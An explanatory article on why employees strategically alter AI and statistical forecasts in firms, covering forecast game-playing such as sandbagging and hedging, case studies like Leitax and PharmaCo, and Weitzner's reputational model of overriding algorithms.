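# Strategic human corrections to AI outputs inside organizations

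## What counts as a strategic correction to an AI output?

A strategic correction is a change that someone makes to an AI output, wholly or partly, because it serves them or their department and not because it is more accurate. Organizations use statistical models and AI systems to forecast sales, score loan applicants, estimate losses and flag people who may need help. In many of them, an employee reviews the output and can change it before anyone acts on it. Employees often change an output to try to get the number right, but sometimes they have strategic reasons. For example, a planner raises a forecast because managers blame planners for empty shelves, or a sales manager lowers one because a bonus depends on beating it.

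The behavior and most of the research on it predate modern AI. Much of the evidence comes from sales forecasts produced with simple statistical software, scoring formulas with a few variables, and cost estimates that people made without a model. The reviewer's position is much the same with a large language model, because someone with their own knowledge and interests still reviews the output before a decision is made. But the size of the effects may differ, so a percentage measured in a supply chain in 2007 needs fresh evidence before anyone applies it to an AI system in 2026.

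### From data to outcome

In a typical pipeline, a model produces an output from data, a person reviews it, a manager makes a decision based on the reviewed output, and an outcome follows. The baseline is the model's output before anyone changes it. A correction is any change a person makes to the baseline, whether or not the change improves it. An override is a correction that replaces the system's recommended decision with a different one, as when a loan officer approves an applicant the model would refuse. An overlay is a rule, usually ordered by management, that shifts many outputs at once, such as adding 5% to every loss estimate. The overseer is the person whose job is to check an output and who has the power to change or reject it.

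People often adjust baseline forecasts before using them to make decisions. The review *Forecasting* (2020) cites a company survey in which 55.6% of forecasts combined statistical methods with judgment and 15.6% used judgment alone. Forecasters in four supply-chain companies changed 75% of their statistical forecasts, according to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), which drew on more than 60,000 forecasts.

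Better models still leave reasons to correct their outputs. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested TimesFM, a large pretrained forecasting model, on daily ticket sales for a Chinese air route. The model predicted ordinary sales through the Spring Festival, when sales actually dropped, and its average error over the holiday was 263%. An AI agent reduced the error to 33% by looking up the same holiday in earlier years and editing the forecast. This result covers only one route and one holiday, and software made the edits, but the record-keeping would suit human editors just as well. The system stores the baseline and final forecast in separate columns, prevents changes to the baseline, and records every edit with the evidence for it. A firm that keeps both columns can calculate the forecast value added, which is the baseline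 error minus the error after correction. It is positive when the correction helped.

An employee with a stake in the result can influence it by changing the inputs, editing the output, intervening at sign-off, or doing nothing. Changing the inputs, for example by entering a higher income for a loan applicant, also changes the baseline, so comparing the baseline with the final figure shows no correction. Edits to the output are the easiest to trace. At sign-off, an overseer can refuse approval, send the figure back, or delay until it is too late to act on it.

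Doing nothing leaves the baseline unchanged, so it does not count as a correction, but it is still a choice. The psychologists Grove and Meehl, writing about clinicians, observed that "not doing anything is, of course, a form of action". An overseer who notices an error and leaves it because it flatters the department has acted strategically. So has an overseer who decides that looking for errors isn't worth the trouble, though this is harder to see.

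*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses a small model to show how that second decision comes about. The AI errs with probability *p*. A reviewer who puts in effort *e* catches an error with probability *q(e)*, so the final output is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q(e)*). If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the reviewer catches half the errors, accuracy rises from 90% to 95%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time and the reviewer still catches half the errors, accuracy rises only from 99% to 99.5%. When pay depends only on accuracy, the reward for the same work is then a tenth of what it was. The paper proves that, under such pay, the cost of keeping reviewers at work grows without limit as the AI's accuracy improves. The theorem describes a simplified worker, and real reviewers may have professional pride, but this kind of pay fairly clearly gives them less reason to check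 as the AI improves.

### One correction, three parts

In a hypothetical case, a model forecasts that a firm will sell 1,000 units of a product next month. The planner who reviews the forecast raises it to 1,070 for reasons that have little to do with one another.

| What the planner did | Units | Part of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Took off the orders of a customer who has just left | −50 | Private information |
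| Read a trend into two good weeks that were chance | +20 | Honest mistake |
| Added a cushion, because managers blame planners when stock runs out | +100 | Self-interested shift |
| What the record shows | +70 | |

Private information is something relevant that the person knows and the model does not. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the standard example, from Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on any given Friday. This Friday Glotz has a broken leg, and anyone who knows it will put the chance near zero. In the planner's case, the lost customer is the fact the model lacks. The fact must be missing from the model, as Feddersen (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*. If the order system had already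 recorded the customer's departure, subtracting another 50 would have counted it twice, and the −50 would count as a mistake.

Meehl accepted that experts might notice broken legs but insisted on scoring their guesses over many cases, because people remember the exceptions they got right. In a meta-analysis of 136 comparisons that Recht cites, the formula was clearly more accurate than the clinician in 46%, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in fewer than 6%. These results are less relevant to the planner because Meehl's question assumed that expert and formula had the same data, which excludes a reviewer who knows something more.

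Some human reviewers do appear to use relevant context that an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) analyzes logs of 5,269 meetings held by advisers at Georgia State University, who worked alongside software that flagged students at academic risk. It tests whether an adviser's choice of intervention was still associated with how the student later fared, after controlling for features an algorithm could have used. For five kinds of intervention, it was. The paper estimates from this that two in three interventions plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked, and the advisers' notes mention money trouble and personal circumstances. Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show expertise, so the true share may be lower. The advisers were also choosing how to help a student, which is a less constrained task than editing a number.

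The planner's +20 is what Feddersen's review calls noise modeling, where people see patterns in random fluctuations and project them forward. Nobody gains from it. The +100 is different because the planner may know that 1,070 is too high. A cushion might be good for the firm if running out costs more than overstocking, but then it belongs in the decision about how much to stock, where others can see it and argue about its size. In the forecast, it looks like an estimate of demand, so a warehouse manager who adds the usual safety stock will cover the same risk twice.

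If sales come in at 950, the baseline of 1,000 misses by 50 and the final forecast of 1,070 misses by 120, so the forecast value added is −70. If a competitor's factory burns down and sales reach 1,080 instead, the baseline misses by 80 and the final forecast by only 10, so the value added is +70. The planner's reasons are the same in both cases. Both self-interested and honest corrections can make a forecast better or worse, so the definition depends on the reason for the change rather than the result.

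The size of the change also doesn't reveal the reason for it. A planner with no stake who has heard about a new order for 70 units would record the same +70. If the lost customer had been worth 120 units, the three parts would have cancelled out and the record would show no change to the baseline.

### Rival explanations, different cures

When a correction makes a forecast worse, self-interest is only one possible explanation. Another is algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) lists the usual explanations for this reluctance: people want to understand a forecast before they accept it, they value making the decision themselves, they start with wrong beliefs about how good the algorithm is, or they prefer dealing with a person. Reviewers who don't dislike algorithms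 may still be overconfident. The forecasters in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* usually felt they had good grounds for their changes and were too sure that the changes would help. A reviewer may also be inattentive, and accept a bad baseline or make a token edit.

These accounts can fit the same data. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, an analysis of those four supply-chain companies, found that upward corrections were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction. The paper interprets this as a sign of optimism. But planners who are blamed for shortages and not for surpluses would produce the same pattern even without optimism, so the direction of the errors cannot distinguish the two explanations. That requires evidence of what the planner stood to gain, which an audit is meant to collect.

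The motive matters because the remedies differ. Training and feedback might teach the planner to distrust two good weeks, but they would not remove the cushion, which the planner added on purpose. Bonuses, meanwhile, may do little to reduce honest errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an experiment with human raters, a bonus for accuracy raised the accuracy of unassisted raters from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that chance could explain. The bonus also did not significantly reduce over-reliance on AI assistance. Badly designed rewards can even introduce strategic behavior. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), 180 people classified images with AI advice. Fixed incentives encouraged participants to game the scheme, while adaptive incentives reduced over-reliance and improved the joint result. Both experiments used narrow tasks with no career at stake, so they are better evidence of the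 limits of bonuses than of what happens in an office.

### Optimism bias and strategic misrepresentation

The best-known attempt to distinguish sincere errors from deliberate distortion comes from research on large construction projects, where people make the forecasts, with or without an algorithm. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) reports that rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and drew about half the expected passengers. One explanation is optimism bias, a sincere tendency to judge the future more favorably than experience warrants. The competing explanation is strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits so that their project gets the money instead of a rival's.

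Flyvbjerg first argued for the second explanation in response to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, who had attributed such overruns to optimism. In *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg (2003) argued that the errors had stayed the same size for 70 years and that honest experts would have learned from them. Kahneman and Lovallo replied that people often fail to learn from their own mistakes, let alone from other people's. They had a good case on this point, because a large project commonly takes 10 to 15 years from first plans to opening, so a forecaster may wait most of a career for feedback.

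Comparing rail with road gives stronger evidence about whether incentives slant forecasts. In the United States, rail projects typically compete with one another for discretionary grants, while road money tends to come in blocks that individual projects don't have to compete for. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) cites a study of 234 traffic forecasts that recorded "deliberately slanted forecasts" as a main cause of error in 25% of rail projects and no road projects. One would expect this difference if incentives drive the slant. But the paper notes that road projects are also more common, which gives their planners more practice and could help explain the difference.

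The paper, which Lovallo had by then joined as a co-author, treats honest error and deception as complementary explanations. Frequent, clear feedback reduces honest error, and well-aligned incentives reduce deception. Weather forecasters have both. Small entrepreneurs have their own money at stake but little practice, and mainly deceive themselves. Computer game companies release games often enough to learn how long they take, but keep announcing dates they will miss in order to hold off competitors. A planner who forecasts the same products every month, and gets complaints only when stock runs out, is closest to the game companies. After long discussions with Kahneman, Flyvbjerg (2021) concludes in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* that both explanations apply, with deception accounting for a larger share as the stakes and political pressure rise.

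Optimism and deliberate underestimation also need different remedies. Flyvbjerg's remedy for optimism is to set aside a project's details and look at how similar projects turned out. Britain's transport ministry adopted this method in 2004. To limit the risk of a cost overrun on a road scheme to 20%, planners add 32% to the estimate, so £100 million becomes £132 million. This is in effect an overlay on human estimates. Honest forecasters have good reason to welcome it, but promoters who wanted the low number do not, and Flyvbjerg holds that such cases also need independent review and penalties.

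Strategic correction is a broader category than strategic misrepresentation, which Flyvbjerg equates with lying. The planner who adds a cushion may not be lying. Someone torn between 1,000 and 1,100 who picks the higher figure because it feels safer has let self-interest influence the forecast, but may sincerely believe the result.

### An employer who knows less

Economists describe the underlying conflict as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal but has its own interests and often knows more. In the invented case, the firm wants the forecast that minimizes the combined cost of shortages and surpluses, while the planner wants to stay out of trouble. If the firm forbids corrections, it loses the 50-unit correction based on the planner's real knowledge of the departed customer. If it allows them, the planner can also add the cushion. Flyvbjerg and colleagues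 add that deception becomes more likely when nobody can say afterwards who was responsible.

People can have a self-interested reason to change an AI output even when no bonus is at stake. They may be serving their department's interests, and research on forecasting in firms describes the resulting games with terms such as sandbagging and hedging. They may also have career concerns, meaning that they want to look able to those who decide on their pay, promotion or continued employment. The idea owes much to *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999), which presents a model in which no contract ties pay to results. Employers set wages by how able a worker seems, so today's performance affects future pay, and the worker has a reason to influence that impression. Holmström showed that this can help or hurt the firm, depending on how far the actions that improve the worker's reputation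 also improve the firm's returns. A planner who checks the order book carefully to earn a name for accuracy is acting on career concerns, and so is one who changes a sound forecast to be seen doing something.

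## What do studies of forecasting in firms show about gaming?

Researchers who study sales forecasting call strategic corrections "game playing". Mello (2009) defines the term in *The Impact of Sales Forecast Game Playing on Supply Chains* as any intentional manipulation of a forecasting process that gives a person, a group or the company an advantage. Mike Gilliland of the software company SAS discusses each of Mello's seven games in *Gaming the forecast*. The table lists typical players, but people in other jobs could play most of these games.

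| Game | Typical player | What happens to the forecast | What the player gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing | A manager whose forecast has to match a sales or financial target | It stays above expected sales | No reprimand for predicting a miss |
| Filtering | A planner whose product is in short supply | It drops to the amount available | A near-perfect accuracy record |
| Hedging | A salesperson who fears unfilled orders | It rises above expected sales | More stock or production capacity |
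| Sandbagging | A salesperson with a quota | It falls below expected sales | An easier quota and a likelier bonus |
| Second-guessing | Anyone who trusts instinct over the data | It moves either way | Often nothing beyond having a say |
| Spinning | Whoever controls the data and the measures | It moves either way | A favorable reaction from a colleague or department |
| Withholding | A salesperson with bad news | It stays too high, because the news never reaches it | A delay before the reprimand |

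Filtering can look like excellent forecasting. Suppose customers want 1,000 units, the factory can make only 800, and a planner cuts the baseline forecast from 1,000 to 800. The firm sells 800, so the planner's forecast has no error and the forecast value added is +200. But a manager who uses that forecast to decide whether to expand the factory won't see the 200 units of unmet demand.

Second-guessing is not always a game. A new product has no sales history, so judgment may be the best guide available. Gilliland advises tracking whether such changes help. In withholding, a salesperson who knows that the quarter will end badly says nothing instead of correcting the forecast, and so faces the boss's anger once, at the end, instead of twice.

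A salesperson may have reason both to hedge, by giving supply planners a high forecast, and to sandbag, by giving sales managers a low one. A common reason to sandbag is that the salesperson's quota depends on the forecast, so a lower forecast makes the quota easier to reach. SAS's *Paul Goodwin on misbehaving forecasting agents* (2016) gives a similar example from earlier research by Goodwin, a forecasting scholar, in which a marketing department deliberately forecast low to impress senior managers by beating the forecast every time.

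Surveys do not settle whether forecasters more often prefer to forecast too low or too high. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) cites an American survey in which 70.4% of respondents preferred to forecast too low, and a British one that found no preference either way. It also cites a study in which 92% of forecasters at a large multinational thought that organizational politics influenced their forecasts, but that study did not examine in which direction. A preference for low forecasts isn't always gaming, because leftover stock can cost a firm more than a missed sale.

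### Three departments, three forecasts

Oliva and Watson (2009), in *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts*, studied a digital camera maker, given the pseudonym Leitax, that was redesigning its forecasting process. CBS News' *Improve Forecast Accuracy by the Consensus Process* describes how three departments each had their own forecast. Sales had a motive for what Mello calls sandbagging, which is keeping a forecast low in order to beat it. Production distrusted the sales figure and worked from its own, which Mello calls second-guessing. Finance always predicted that the company would meet its financial targets, which kept analysts happy. Mello calls this enforcing. Leitax swung between having too much stock and running out.

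Oliva and Watson attribute intentional bias in forecasts to misaligned incentives and the way power is distributed in the organization, and unintentional bias to blind spots in information and procedure. Leitax had many such blind spots. According to the business school INSEAD, staff passed around spreadsheets containing variables that nobody had explained, and shared other news in hallways and the break room. A production planner with a bad number might have been misled by sales or might have misread a column.

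The redesign put a new group, separate from the three departments, in charge of forecasting. Each department supplied its information in an agreed format, and the group merged it into a common folder. Sales, operations and finance then each made a forecast from that folder. CBS News adds two statistical forecasts, one using the company's own data and the other market data. Every month the group met the heads of sales, production and finance to agree on one forecast for the whole company.

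INSEAD describes the combined figure as an average in which each department's weight depended on the accuracy of its past forecasts. A department that wants to keep its influence therefore has to forecast honestly most of the time. Suppose sales has a weight of one half and cuts its forecast by 100 units. The combined figure falls by 50. If a record of forecasts that were too low later reduces sales' weight to one fifth, the same cut lowers the combined figure by only 20.

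Forecast accuracy rose sharply, although accounts of the case differ on the figures. INSEAD reports that accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, inventory fell from $55 million to $23 million, and inventory turns (the number of times a year the firm sells through its stock) rose from 12 to 26. CBS News reports that accuracy rose from under 50% to nearly 90% and inventory fell from 11 weeks' worth to 7.

These gains don't show how much gaming the redesign removed. Leitax changed the information people had, how it combined their forecasts and how much influence each department had, all at the same time. Better spreadsheets alone might have produced much of the improvement. There was also no similar company without the redesign to compare it with.

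Oliva and Watson found that a redesigned system generates new biases. In an example from INSEAD, a department could put false information into the common folder to make the other departments' forecasts worse and increase the weight given to its own. The independent group therefore has to check what goes into the folder, which costs money and can slow the process down.

### Bias from a job title alone

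The argument that bias at Leitax was intentional is based on what each department stood to gain. In a laboratory, researchers can assign roles and rewards and compare the resulting forecasts. Pennings and colleagues did this in *Coordinating judgmental forecasting* (2018), which simulated planning across departments. Giving participants a departmental role with no reward attached produced an intentional bias equal to 8% of the forecast. Adding incentives that matched the role raised the bias to 14%.

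More than half of the bias therefore appeared before anyone could be rewarded for it. If people in firms behave the same way, removing a salesperson's bonus would not be enough to make the forecast neutral. Someone who sees stockouts as the main danger may pad a forecast for the department's sake, without planning to profit from it.

The experiment also tested the kind of weighting that INSEAD describes at Leitax. Weighting forecasts by past accuracy halved the biases. Another scheme, which explicitly corrected biased inputs, reduced biases by 35%. The two figures may not be comparable, because the 35% covers unintentional as well as intentional bias. If the weighting works about as well in a firm, reduced gaming probably contributed to the improvement at Leitax, and some gaming probably remained.

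Other experiments find that roles affect forecasting. Onkal, Sayım and Lawrence asked groups to agree on a forecast, and gave the members of some groups organizational roles to play. Those members agreed less with their group's consensus than people without roles did, so a group can approve a forecast that several of its members don't believe. *Mind the Gap between Demand and Supply* (Protzner, 2015) found that the effect of a departmental role on accuracy depends on how inclined the person is toward cooperation or conflict, so two salespeople with the same bonus may correct the same baseline differently.

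Participants in these experiments did not risk a job or a relationship with a boss, and they could not draw on years of knowledge about a real product. The 8% and 14% figures are good evidence that roles and incentives cause bias, but they are not a reliable estimate of how large that bias is in any particular company.

### A small bonus for accuracy

Some of the most detailed evidence from inside a firm comes from a pharmaceutical company with more than 40,000 employees, called PharmaCo in the study. Scheele's 2017 thesis, *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, reports on 14 interviews in six countries, three workshops, an internal survey and the firm's own forecast data. The thesis extends joint work with Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker.

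At PharmaCo, product managers in the sales units forecast demand three months ahead. Demand managers, who managed inventory, could challenge the forecasts in a monthly meeting, but the product managers made the final decision. For four example products over 48 months, forecasts exceeded demand by 16.2% on average. People made these forecasts, and Scheele measured them against sales, not a computer baseline, so the study is about forecast bias in general, not corrections to a model.

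The pay system gave product managers little reason to forecast accurately. Their bonus was based 38% on revenue and market share, 30% on company profit and 32% on personal objectives, with no part tied to forecast accuracy. A high forecast, however, meant more stock and so less risk of losing a sale.

The interviews support this explanation. A demand manager in Eastern Europe said of the product managers, "They always plan with buffers in their forecasts." In the internal survey, half of the demand managers were dissatisfied with forecast accuracy, and of those, 70% blamed motivation and incentives, while 30% blamed a lack of skill. This evidence is weakened by being one department's opinions of another. The product manager whom Scheele quotes admitted only to putting sales ahead of accuracy and running a big campaign even if it spoiled the forecast.

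Comparing forecasts with sales would miss some of the resulting corrections. Supply managers were not allowed to change a forecast, which one of them called "a holy thing". When they mistrusted it, they and the demand managers adjusted production requirements and stock levels instead.

In July 2009 PharmaCo announced a pilot in one large European country, and in January 2010 it added forecast accuracy to the product managers' bonus targets. Accuracy was 1 minus the ratio of absolute error to actual sales, with a minimum of zero. If sales were 100 units, a forecast of 120 scored 80%, and a forecast of 200 or more scored zero. In Scheele's example from the prescription business, the new target counted for 6% of a product manager's bonus. The bonus was 12% of annual salary, so about 0.7% of salary depended on accuracy.

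| | 12 months before the announcement | 6 months of planning | 12 months with the new bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, prescription medicines | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy, consumer products | 55.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Share of forecasts too high, prescription medicines | 58.0% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| Share of forecasts too high, consumer products | 68.6% | 61.1% | 55.4% |

An unbiased forecaster would forecast too high about half the time. Both product groups moved toward that rate, even though the bonus was based on accuracy, not bias. The accuracy gain was clear in consumer products but small in prescription medicines. A government price cut may have hidden part of the gain in prescription medicines, because wholesalers postponed orders from May to June 2010. When Scheele excluded those two months and controlled for differences between products, the estimated gain was 3.9 percentage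 points.

Much of the fall in overly high forecasts came before the bonus took effect. In prescription medicines, the share of such forecasts was lowest during the six planning months, though Scheele warns that seasonal effects may distort those figures. Still, the timing fits the managers' own view that the money mattered less than the attention. The head of product management for prescription medicines thought the main change was that product managers now had to explain their results to a superior, and that people dislike reporting a missed target. That motive is closer to a career concern than to a response to pay.

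The pilot had no comparison group, and Scheele notes that other events could have affected the result. The thesis therefore turns to a mathematical model and laboratory experiments. In the model, a salesperson knows more about demand than the operations department does and sends it a forecast *f*. Operations then orders *q* units, and demand turns out to be *D*. On top of a fixed salary, the salesperson earns

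*b* × min(*D*, *q*) − *p*ₒ × max(*f* − *D*, 0) − *p*ᵤ × max(*D* − *f*, 0)

where *b* is the bonus for each unit sold, *p*ₒ is the penalty for each unit by which the forecast was too high, and *p*ᵤ is the penalty for each unit by which it was too low.

Without penalties, a salesperson who cared only about money would always want operations to order more. Operations would know this and ignore the forecast, so it would carry no information. Real forecasts do carry information. PharmaCo's were too high, but they still rose and fell with demand. Scheele attributes the difference partly to an aversion to lying, which limits how far people will inflate a number.

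Equal penalties for forecasting too high and too low would not remove the padding. If an honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, raising it by one unit increases the penalty half the time and reduces it half the time, so the expected penalty hardly changes. But operations may order more, which raises expected sales and the bonus, so a little padding pays. If *p*ₒ is larger than *p*ᵤ, the extra unit costs the salesperson (*p*ₒ − *p*ᵤ)/2 on average. For example, if the bonus is €2 per unit sold and each unit added to the forecast raises expected sales by a quarter of a unit, padding earns €0.50 per unit, and a €1 difference between the penalties cancels that gain.

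Consistent with this reasoning, the University of Cologne's *Using the right incentives to improve forecast accuracy* reports that the schemes that worked best in the laboratory penalized forecasts that were too high more heavily than those that were too low. Participants also gave more weight to a penalty for error than to a reward for sales, so a firm may need smaller penalties than the formula implies. But this remedy only suits people who gain from high forecasts. A salesperson whose quota depends on the forecast already has a reason to forecast low, and a heavier penalty on high forecasts would add another.

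### When planners change a computer's forecast

The studies of Leitax and PharmaCo examine why people distort forecasts. Other studies compare a computer's baseline forecast with the version people have changed. This is closer to reviewing an AI output, but the motive for the changes usually has to be inferred.

The largest body of early evidence comes from four British-based companies, three manufacturers and a retailer, that Fildes, Goodwin and their co-authors studied. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* is a working paper on the companies' data from 2003 to 2005. The companies used software that projected past sales forward with simple methods. A food manufacturer changed 92% of the software's forecasts, a pharmaceutical company 63% and a maker of household products 61%. The retailer changed 14% in one product group and 8% in the other. Because most of the 66,068 forecasts were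 the retailer's weekly ones, the overall share changed is only 19%, far below the 75% average for the companies.

Whether a change helped depended heavily on its direction. The table gives the errors as percentages of actual sales. The median is the middle error when all are ranked by size. A few very bad forecasts can raise the average, even though Fildes and colleagues removed the most extreme values.

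| Corrections | Median error, before and after | Average error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20.2% → 17.6% | 29.1% → 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 20.7% → 15.7% | 46.9% → 26.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 21.2% → 43.2% | 32.1% → 64.9% |
| Retailer, downward | 25.0% → 20.9% | 40.9% → 28.5% |

Downward corrections helped on every measure. At the manufacturers, upward corrections reduced the median error slightly but increased the average error a lot, which means a minority did great damage. The average error fell by 3.6 percentage points across all the manufacturers' corrections, and by more than 20 points across the downward ones alone.

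Part of this gap comes from the way percentage errors work. If sales are 100 units, a forecast of zero is off by 100%, while a forecast of 400 is off by 300%, so forecasts that are too high can produce larger percentage errors. But upward corrections were also less likely to move the baseline in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' smaller corrections, 55% of upward changes and 63% of downward changes went the right way. Among the larger ones, 74% of upward changes and 79% of downward changes did.

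Larger corrections did better than small ones, whether they raised or lowered the forecast. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* suggests that people make large changes only when they have good information, because senior managers may notice if a large change goes wrong. Many small changes looked more like a "calling card" to show that the forecaster was still doing the job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings changed more of the forecasts that came up early, then accepted the later ones once they felt they had done enough to justify the meeting. This is only an anecdote, but it describes a motive unrelated to any bonus.

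Fildes and colleagues tested whether upward corrections went the wrong way because planners were right about a promotion but expected its effect a month too early. If so, a wrong-way correction should seldom follow another one. But when the manufacturers' planners made an upward correction just after a wrong-way correction, it went the wrong way again 43.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that the planners were too optimistic, although hedging against stockouts would also produce repeated upward errors. The working paper assumes that each correction reflects information about the market. The forecasters said in interviews that accuracy was one of their aims, but their forecasting meetings generally included people from sales and marketing, who may have had other aims.

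The retailer's upward corrections roughly doubled the average error, and 83% of them were too large or went the wrong way. When asked what they were doing, the forecasters revealed that they were often estimating the level that demand would rarely exceed. They might raise a forecast from 500 to 550 because 550 units of stock would cover almost any week. Without this explanation, the errors look like terrible judgment or heavy padding. The estimate was a reasonable thing to want, but the forecasters called it a forecast, so other managers could mistake it for expected sales. They had also never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable.

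The retailer's software also produced poor baseline forecasts, which were less accurate on average than repeating the previous week's sales. Forecasts that poor give planners an honest reason to intervene. A better model would leave fewer errors to fix, so the gains from downward corrections in these companies may not carry over to a modern AI system. The motives for padding could remain, because they don't depend on the model's quality.

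Fildes and Goodwin's 15-year study of a pharmaceutical company, *Stability in the inefficient use of forecasting systems* (2021), suggests that such habits can last. Managers believed they used their statistical software extensively, but they produced most of their forecasts by overriding it. SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (2 of 2)* (2020) describes two layers of changes. Forecasters first altered the computer's figure to match how they thought it should look, for example by replacing a straight line with a product life-cycle curve. Product managers then added what they called market intelligence. The value added by these changes was small and often negative.

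According to SAS's *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), which draws on an earlier version of the study, only 51.3% of changes based on market intelligence improved accuracy, and fewer than 45% of the smallest ones did. Direction mattered here too. As Feddersen summarizes the results, large downward changes added value, while upward changes, especially small ones, reduced accuracy on average.

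Fildes and Goodwin also came closer to observing a motive than the four-company data allowed. Feddersen reports that managers in the study adjusted forecasts to satisfy colleagues who wanted smooth-looking models, even when those models fitted past noise. This resembles Mello's spinning, because the adjustments were meant to make the forecasts more welcome. They may also have been sincere, if the managers themselves preferred smooth-looking models.

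### Corrections to AI forecasts

Two more recent studies examine systems that their researchers call AI. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) analyzed more than 1.4 million forecasting decisions at a bakery business over 69 months, during which the business introduced an AI sales forecasting system. Staff soon came to rely on the system, and forecast errors fell. On the whole, errors rose when people overrode it.

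The bakery's forecasts would have been more accurate if managers had left the AI's numbers alone. But the system was meant to reduce forecast error and so avoid baking too much, and over time both forecasts and sales fell. This could happen because a shop that bakes less sells out earlier, so its records show lower sales but don't count the customers who left with nothing. If so, a manager who raised the AI's forecast to keep the shelves full could have helped the business while making the forecast less accurate. Fahse and Schmitt conclude that the smallest forecast error does not always produce the best business result.

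The bakery study used digital records of what people did, so it can show that overrides increased error but not why people made them. A manager who raised a forecast might have been protecting sales, guarding against complaints about empty shelves, or misreading a busy weekend.

People may also correct an AI system differently just because it is AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analyzed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based one. Corrections depended mainly on the system's performance. People lowered forecasts that had been running too high, raised those running too low, and made smaller changes as the system improved.

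When forecasts performed equally badly, people still made larger corrections to those they believed came from AI than to those they believed came from a traditional model. McKinley and colleagues attribute this to disappointment, because people expect more from AI. The experiments are better evidence of the label's effect than a retailer's change of system, which changes the forecasts as well as the label. The study was not designed to detect gaming.

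The finding gives firms a reason to interpret their own records cautiously. If corrections grow after a company introduces an AI system that makes visible mistakes, planners may be reacting strongly to those mistakes rather than starting to protect their bonuses. But a planner who wanted a higher number all along could also cite the AI's last error as a reason to add 100 units.

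## Why would a worker overrule an algorithm that is usually right?

Workers may overrule an algorithm that is usually right because making a correction looks like a sign of ability. A planner who pads a forecast wants a higher number, but this kind of correction helps the worker whichever way the number moves. An employee who accepts every output gives the boss little reason to keep paying for a human opinion. In a mathematical model by Weitzner, an economist at McGill University, this concern gives workers a rational reason to overrule an algorithm that they know is more accurate than they are.

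*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) presents an earlier version of this idea, also in a theoretical model. In the model, decision makers who care about their reputation contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often, and some avoid asking for advice even when it is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome then slant their recommendations because they expect the decision maker to go against them. Levy's advisers are people, but a team that builds an algorithm could also slant its recommendations if it expected users to overrule them.

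### Why the able can't be the only ones who override

In Weitzner's model, a worker forecasts something with two equally likely outcomes, such as whether the firm will have to borrow next quarter. The worker has a private opinion, which Weitzner calls a signal, and also sees the algorithm's prediction. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's forecast and eventually the outcome, but never the private opinion.

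Workers are equally likely to be high-skill or low-skill. They know which they are, but the manager does not. In this example, which uses invented percentages, a low-skill worker's opinion is right 60% of the time, the algorithm 70%, and a high-skill worker's opinion 90%. Workers care only about how likely the manager thinks they are to be high-skill, because their future pay depends on it.

Without an algorithm, this concern for reputation does no harm. Workers can impress the manager only by being right, so they all report their own opinions, and 75% of forecasts are right on average. The algorithm should raise that to 80%, because high-skill workers would keep reporting their own opinions while low-skill workers would report the algorithm's prediction.

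A low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm is probably wrong. Out of 100 forecasts, only the worker is right in 18 (60% × 30%) and only the algorithm is right in 28 (70% × 40%), so the worker is right in 18 of the 46 disagreements, or 39%. A high-skill worker who disagrees is right 79% of the time.

If the manager expects only high-skill workers to override, the manager will take any override as proof of high skill, even if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Low-skill workers would then override too, so the manager's expectation would be mistaken. Weitzner proves that the efficient use of the algorithm can never be an equilibrium, a situation where the manager's beliefs match what workers do and no worker would gain by acting differently.

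Low-skill workers also wouldn't override the algorithm every time they disagreed with it. If they did, all workers would be reporting their own opinions, and the manager would again judge them only on whether they were right. But a low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm is more likely to be right if they follow it.

The equilibrium lies in between, with low-skill workers overriding in some share *x* of their disagreements. If the algorithm is wrong in a case given to 100 high-skill and 100 low-skill workers, then on average 90 high-skill workers have the right opinion and report it, while 60 low-skill workers have the right opinion but only 60*x* report it. A manager who sees a correct override therefore puts the chance that the worker is high-skill at 90/(90 + 60*x*). The table shows the manager's belief that a worker is high-skill for three values of *x*.

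| | Low-skill workers never override (*x* = 0) | They override in every disagreement (*x* = 1) | Equilibrium (*x* ≈ 0.78) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker overrode and was right | 100% | 60% | 66% |
| Worker overrode and was wrong | 100% | 20% | 24% |
| Worker followed and was right | 47% | 60% | 57% |
| Worker followed and was wrong | 9% | 20% | 16% |
| What a low-skill worker who disagrees can expect from overriding | 100% | 36% | 41% |
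| What the same worker can expect from following | 32% | 44% | 41% |

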